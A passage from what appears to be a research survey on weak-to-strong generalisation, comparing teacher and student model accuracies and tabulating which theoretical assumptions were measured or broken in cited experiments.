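| 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| 10.9% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| 18.9% (the student itself) | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

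The teacher's accuracy more than quadrupled from the first row to the last, while the student's changed by about a point. The training problems came from a different set, on which the teachers may have differed less. Still, the theorems about projections onto a function class don't cover this kind of training, because the student does not minimise its distance from the teacher's function.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use each trained student as the next teacher and report that the gains compound. Burns and colleagues tried a similar chain without a filter. It helped on chess puzzles, where a single large step worked badly, but made little difference on the language benchmarks and none on preference data. Medvedev and colleagues' limit on chains of students doesn't apply to the filtered version, because true labels can add new information at each step.

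### Conditions measured and conditions broken

The table covers this section's language model experiments and Yao and colleagues' measurements of decodability.

| Assumption | What was measured | Broken on purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex function class | Gain against misfit, with linear heads (Charikar and colleagues; Mulgund and Pabbaraju) | Only on synthetic data, though full fine-tuning gives it up by default | Gain follows misfit, and fully fine-tuned students still gain |
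| Truth lies in the student's class | Loss of students trained on true labels (Mulgund and Pabbaraju) | No, it fails by itself on real data | Students gain, but by less than the misfit |
| Student can't easily copy the teacher | Share of the gap closed at equal teacher accuracy (Burns and colleagues) | Yes | Falls from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Differing features | Overlap of features (Xue and colleagues) | No | Predicts the student's error |
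| Differing mistakes | Similarity before training (Goel and colleagues) | No | Correlation with improvement of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for accuracy |
| Benign overfitting | Accuracy during training (Burns and colleagues) | No | Learning the teacher's mistakes is harmful when the student is much larger |
| Early stopping | Best against final accuracy (Burns and colleagues) | Yes, in short training runs | Training to the end costs 5 to 15 points of the gap, but students still gain |
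| Good enough teacher | Three teachers for one student (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | Yes, for reinforcement learning on mathematics | Student's accuracy changes by about one point |
| Student stronger than its teacher | Models trained on their own labels (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | Yes | Improvement of about 6 points on multiple-choice questions |
| Latent concept | Five weak labels in the prompt (Burns and colleagues) | No | Matches or beats ordinary fine-tuning for the largest students |
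| Linear decodability | Probe accuracy across checkpoints | No | Rises with the student's accuracy |
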